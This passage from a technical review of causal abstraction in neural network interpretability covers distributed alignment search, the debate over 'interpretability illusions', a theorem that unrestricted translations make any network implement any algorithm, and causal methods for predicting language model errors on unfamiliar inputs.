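Later in 2023, *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues) applied the method to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. Its version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, so researchers don't have to search for that number separately. The task was to determine whether a price fell between two limits, and Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

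They compared four algorithms that all solve the task. One checks the lower limit first and leaves the rest to the output step, and another checks both limits separately. Both reached an IIA of at least 85%. The other two, which use the distance from the midpoint or treat the range as a single unit, peaked at about 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation. The study was a large step up from work on networks built for one task, though the rotation alone had 16.8 million adjustable parameters.

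DAS is now a fairly routine tool. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) included it in *pyvene*, an open-source software library. In one demonstration, a language model had to choose "he" or "she" after a name. Probes predicted the gender perfectly from almost every location in the model, but DAS found far fewer locations where swapping the gender information changed the pronoun.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model represents months in a circle, so one might guess that it adds by moving around the circle. DAS located the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer at the last word of the question. IIA for the starting month was nearly 100% just before one block of layer 18 and fell by about 80 points just after it. The answer appeared at the same stage.

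The researchers then swapped states between month questions and plain sums. When they copied the state for "six months after August" into a sum, Llama tended to output 14, because August is month 8 and 6 + 8 = 14. Such swaps gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting outputs that were exactly 100 too high. So Llama adds ordinary numbers first and converts the result to a month later. Even when Llama got the month question wrong, the swap revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. This evidence is much more informative than a single IIA because a result from one task correctly predicted the result in another.

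### Can a subspace be an illusion?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that a swap can work even when the network doesn't normally use the subspace. For example, suppose a network copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so x reaches the output only through the third.

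With base 1 and source 5, swapping along the direction that mixes the first two units equally changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output equals the source number for every pair of numbers. The first unit differs between inputs but doesn't affect the output, and it determines how far the swap moves the hidden units. The swap therefore changes the second unit, which can affect the output but is normally constant. Makelov and colleagues call these two directions disconnected and dormant, respectively. A search that rewards only the right output can't distinguish this combination from the third unit, because both have an IIA of 100%.

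They argue that such combinations are common in language models' MLP layers, whose internal activations include many directions with no effect on what follows. In GPT-2, DAS found a direction in such a layer that seemed to encode the order of two names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They don't reject subspace swaps altogether, but they advise looking for further evidence of how the model uses a direction. In the residual stream, the main channel that connects a model's layers, they found a direction for name order that held up in experiments of this kind.

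In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger, Icard and colleagues accept that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". They see the existence of these directions as a fact about the network's geometry, and they argue that the copying network really does contain more than one valid abstraction.

They also criticize the test for illusions, which removes the part of a direction that can't affect the output and checks whether the rest still works. In the copying network, they apply it to the third unit, the obviously correct answer. The remaining part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it with base 1 and source 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct answer fails the test.

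However, the failure depends on leaving the remaining part shorter than length 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, the direction gives exactly 5 and the failure disappears. Wu and colleagues note that their critics' code does this rescaling, but they wrongly say that it would make the failure worse. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the example doesn't show that the test works either. The reply is still right that, more generally, a genuine representation can include parts that later layers ignore.

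Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. The direction in GPT-2's MLP layers had an IIA of at most 4.2%, on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time, so DAS had hardly found anything. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on how much the swap narrows the gap between the two names' scores, which can change a lot without changing the model's answer. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. When Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer, in line with the original results.

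The reply weakens the evidence that DAS often misleads people in practice, but the copying network still counts against treating a perfect IIA as proof of where a network stores something. Wu and colleagues credit the critics with a better understanding of DAS.

### One language for many methods

Geiger and colleagues claim that the general theory also unifies mechanistic interpretability, and they restate many methods in its terms. The restatement achieves more for some methods than for others.

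Activation patching fits the theory best, since it is usually another name for an interchange intervention. In some patching studies, researchers ask whether a layer carries the whole effect of the input on the output. In the theory's terms, they are testing a three-variable chain in which the input affects the output only through that layer.

Ablation, which damages part of a network to see what it can no longer do, also fits the theory, but the matching algorithm has only an input, an output and a variable for whether the damage has happened. If researchers try to erase the concept "dog", the algorithm predicts that captions for pictures of dogs will get worse and nothing else will change. It has no variable for the concept or its possible values, so, as Geiger and colleagues point out, an ablation can show that a network uses a concept but not how.

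Sparse autoencoders fit the theory only approximately. These are small networks that translate a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, few of them active at once, and then translate back. Training balances accurate reconstruction against keeping few features active. Geiger and colleagues would count this as a bijective translation if reconstruction were perfect, but in practice there is always some error. Even without error, most combinations of feature values would match no state of the layer, because there are far more features than units. Setting one feature may therefore disturb others, which the laws of an intervention algebra rule out. Researchers must also work out which features, if any, correspond to an algorithm's variables, whereas DAS starts from the variables.

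The theory is still changing. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) rebuilt it in category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. They treat an intervention as one kind of query to a model, and they restate the old condition as a rule that translating and then querying the algorithm must give the same result as querying the network and then translating. Constructive abstraction, interchange interventions and rotated subspaces are all special cases, and the rule extends to quantum circuits.

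Lorenz and Tull's version also suggests a stricter standard. The network must match the algorithm under interventions, and each mechanism of the algorithm must also correspond to its own arrangement of parts in the network. They leave open how often typical abstractions meet this standard.

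## Does every network implement every algorithm?

A rotation is a simple translation, but the general theory allows any translation that loses no information, however complicated. This raises an old philosophical problem. If a physical system runs a program whenever someone can match its states to the program's states, almost everything runs every program.

### The rock and the wall

The best-known versions of this "triviality argument" come from the philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B and A, while a rock warming in the sun passes through three different physical states. If we label the rock's first and third states A and its second B, its history matches the program's. Searle similarly said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor.

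David Chalmers answered in the 1990s that such labels cover only what did happen, while a program also determines what would have happened from other starting points. In his account, a program's state is a list of values. Each value has its own part of the physical system, and these parts must affect one another as the program's rules require.

Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to make this idea exact. They define implementation as follows:

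A system L implements an algorithm H, relative to a class C of admissible translations, if H is a constructive abstraction of τ(L) for some translation τ in C.

We may first re-describe the system in new variables, then group those variables and match them to the algorithm's. L is itself a causal model, so any claim about a brain starts with a choice of how to model the brain. Whether L implements the algorithm then depends on which translations C allows, which could be only rotations or every possible translation.

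### A circuit with no second comparison

A small circuit called M\* is an example of what a permissive C allows. M\* does the pairs task from psychology, where the usual algorithm compares the items in each pair, stores the results as B1 and B2, and checks whether they agree. M\* also has two inner variables, D1 and D2. D1 is 1 if the first pair matches, but D2 is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2.

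B2 appears nowhere in M\*, but we can recover it by checking whether D1 equals D2:

| First pair | Second pair | D1 | D2 (the answer) | B2: does D1 equal D2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| same | different | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| different | same | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different | different | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Replacing D2 with this new variable loses no information, and it turns M\* into the usual algorithm. Every hard intervention on the algorithm then has a counterpart in M\*. To set B1 to 1, we fix D1 at 1 and give D2 a new rule, "A3 equals A4", because the answer now depends only on the second pair. (The paper has B1 set to 0 here, but these changes fit 1. For 0, the new rule would have to be "A3 differs from A4".)

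So M\* implements the algorithm if C includes this translation. But D1 has no effect on M\*'s output, and nothing in the circuit compares the second pair separately until we rewire D2 to do so. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that many people will feel M\* doesn't really run the algorithm.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. If researchers may use any bijective translation of each layer, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

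- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so the network loses no information about the input.
- Each possible output is reachable from every layer, by some setting of that layer's activations.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
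- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly weighted transformers (the usual design for language models) meet the second condition with probability 1, if we treat the weights as exact real numbers. The theorem covers interchange interventions, including swaps that copy states from runs that already had states swapped in, but not arbitrary settings of the activations.

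The proof works one layer at a time. Because a layer reaches only countably many states and a single coordinate can take any real value, we can choose a translation in which each coordinate alone identifies the layer's whole state. The coordinate assigned to B1 then determines the value of B1, simply because it determines everything about the input.

A swap mixes serial numbers from different runs. The mixture never occurs in normal use, so we can choose which activations it translates back to. We work out the algorithm's answer from the serial numbers, then choose unused activations that make the later layers give that answer. In effect, the translation supplies the answers. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

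### Can anyone learn such a translation?

A translation might exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons as they are, a linear map (as in DAS), and a RevNet. A RevNet is a neural network that can transform activations nonlinearly but is exactly reversible.

On the pairs task, IIA with linear maps fell substantially in the third layer of a trained network, but with RevNets it was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80%.

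A more telling experiment used networks that the researchers had taught a known algorithm through interchange intervention training. P, Q and R each mean that a certain pair of objects matches. The formulas "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. With linear maps, the formula that each network had learned scored about 100% in the second layer, while the alternative formula scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With RevNets, the gap almost vanished in the first network, and both formulas scored 100% in the second.

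The researchers also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In one story, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and Kristi gives it to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which represents the order in which the names appear. RevNets reached an IIA of about 100% on untrained models of every size, although only the two largest models learned the task when trained. The largest started to learn it around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect IIA from the start. With a linear map, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

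These results go beyond the theorem, which doesn't cover networks that fail the task. They are possible because IIA measures only outputs after a swap, and a flexible enough map can make those outputs match the algorithm's.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the results differently, writing that Sutter and colleagues found such translations "strikingly difficult" to identify and that even reversible networks (RevNets) couldn't learn them. This is accurate for one algorithm, which stores the first object itself and scored about 50% with every kind of map. For that algorithm, a RevNet could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but stayed at or below 55% on 1.28 million. Training on the language models was also slow, with long plateaus and sudden jumps, and it failed for one of five versions of the largest model. But the RevNets succeeded in most cases, so practical difficulty is a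 weak defense against the theorem.

### Would a limit to linear maps help?

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear translations. The theorem then no longer applies, and linear maps did distinguish the two formulas. But this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which researchers would like to test.

So far, the assumption has held up well in large language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard, who cite work from as late as 2026, know of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable in non-linear form. The closest cases are days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged in a helix, but a linear map can still pick out the subspace that contains the whole shape. The clearer exceptions, such as the "onion" representations, come from small networks trained on a single task.

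Sutter and colleagues call the choice a dilemma and advise deciding case by case. Researchers may miss real structure if they use linear maps, and they can find structure that isn't there if they use unrestricted ones.

### The reply: true, but not much of an explanation

Icard led the writing of the philosophical reply. In it, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the permissive definition, with no limit on C, and so concede that a network can implement every algorithm the theorem covers. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much.

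They accept it because of the interventionist view of explanation, associated with James Woodward, which holds that explaining something means knowing what would change it. Even a contrived translation provides this knowledge. For each change to the algorithm, some operation on the network has the predicted effect, and one variable can be changed without changing the others. They compare the theorem to older results, such as Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 argument that a good regulator of a system must contain a model of it. People usually welcome such results as discoveries about what successful systems have in common.

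This control is real, but anyone who can write arbitrary activations into a layer and already knows the algorithm's answers can make the network output those answers. In the theorem's construction, the translation contains the answers, so a successful intervention is hardly evidence about how the network works. The reply therefore depends on its second half, the account of what makes an explanation good.

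Part of that account concerns representation. When we say that a child solves the pairs task by running the algorithm, we imply that something in the child's head means "those two faces have the same expression". Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria for whether an internal state R represents a property P:

- **Information:** R carries information about P.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to do the task.
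- **Misrepresentation:** R can be wrong about P.

B2 meets all three. It matches the relation between the faces, the output depends on it, and if we set it to 0 when both faces are smiling, both B2 and the answer are wrong.

The third criterion causes trouble for the permissive definition. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except on one pair of different faces, which put it in its usual state for "same". It seems natural to say that the network has misrepresented those faces. But we could write a second algorithm with this exception built in. The second algorithm fits the network perfectly, and according to it the network has made no mistake. To say that the network got something wrong, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well, and the definition of implementation gives no reason to do so.

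Geiger, Harding and Icard's reason is that a good explanation has to hold for new inputs. Researchers see only a small sample of what a system does, most tasks have no complete list of cases, and researchers often want to predict how the system will behave after further training. If a child who can compare faces also learns to tell up from down, the algorithm implies that the child will be able to compare pairs of arrows too, because "up" and "down" can serve as values of A3 and A4. If the child fails, B2 represented, at best, only whether faces were the same.

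### Predicting when a language model will be wrong

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang and Tao, with Icard, Diyi Yang and Potts, tested whether causal variables help predict if a language model's answers to unfamiliar questions are right. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks: checking whether a price lies between two limits, completing sentences with the right name, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to "unlearn" Harry Potter.

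Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works like this for prices:

1. Use DAS on ordinary questions to find where the model stores the result of comparing the price with a limit.
2. Give the model an unfamiliar question, for example with Turkish lira instead of dollars.
3. Copy the stored result from this run into several ordinary runs that the model gets right.
4. Count how often the outputs change as the algorithm predicts. The more often they do, the more likely it is that the answer to the unfamiliar question is right.

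They compared this with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to predict correctness from its activations. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The confidence column gives the best of four versions.

| Change to the questions | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Probe at causal location | Counterfactual simulation |
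|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: new currency format | 96 → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Names: another language | 98 → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Facts: different examples in prompt | 90 → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions: distracting text | 65 → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: reworded prompt | 97 → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

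Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than those of earlier methods. It had no such lead on ordinary questions, where a probe scored higher on prices (0.955 to 0.907) and confidence scored higher on exam questions (0.810 to 0.785). A second new method, value probing, was only occasionally competitive. It trains a classifier to recognize the variable's values and treats an unclear value as a sign of error.

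Locations with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but some locations in early layers had a high IIA and predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the variables at these locations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

The study is good evidence that causal variables are useful for prediction. It is weaker evidence that contrived implementations explain little, because Huang and colleagues used only linear maps and so had no contrived implementation to compare. One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing this. When they tested the name task with names that had not appeared in training, no map worked for the untrained model, not even a RevNet, but for the trained model the RevNet scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well.

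### Which objections does the reply answer?

That experiment largely answers the worry about untrained networks. An untrained network may implement the name algorithm in the permissive sense, but the claim fails when the names change, so it explains little. Testing on ordinary held-out data would not have revealed this, because the RevNets did well on new sentences with familiar names.

The reply only partly answers a puzzle from an online forum. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that are always equal in the data, only one of which affects the output. An algorithm that computes the output from the wrong input can still pass as a valid abstraction, but it makes false predictions once the inputs differ. A commenter suggested adding a condition to the explanation, "valid when the inputs are equal". The post's author,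 who had discussed the puzzle with Geiger and Icard, responded that this would fix the predictions but would not make the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

On Geiger, Harding and Icard's view, the explanation is poor because it fails on new inputs. This verdict is right, but their view delivers it only after someone has tried an input on which the explanation fails. That is often easy to do with a neural network, but harder when nobody has noticed that two properties always occur together.

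Competing explanations are the hardest case. In a 2025 paper that Sutter and colleagues cite, Maxime Méloux and others found that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit several parts of it. Khanzadeh and colleagues' 2026 method searches for interventions where rival explanations predict different results, but there may be no such interventions if each explanation can have its own RevNet.

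Prediction on new inputs doesn't always decide between two algorithms either. "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" agree on every possible input, and so do M\* and the usual algorithm for the pairs task. Such algorithms can still lead us to expect different errors from an imperfect network, or different results from further training. For example, a network with a separate comparison for the second pair could reuse it in a new task, while M\* has no such comparison to reuse. Geiger, Harding and Icard list further training among the things a good explanation should predict, but Huang and colleagues tested only new inputs.
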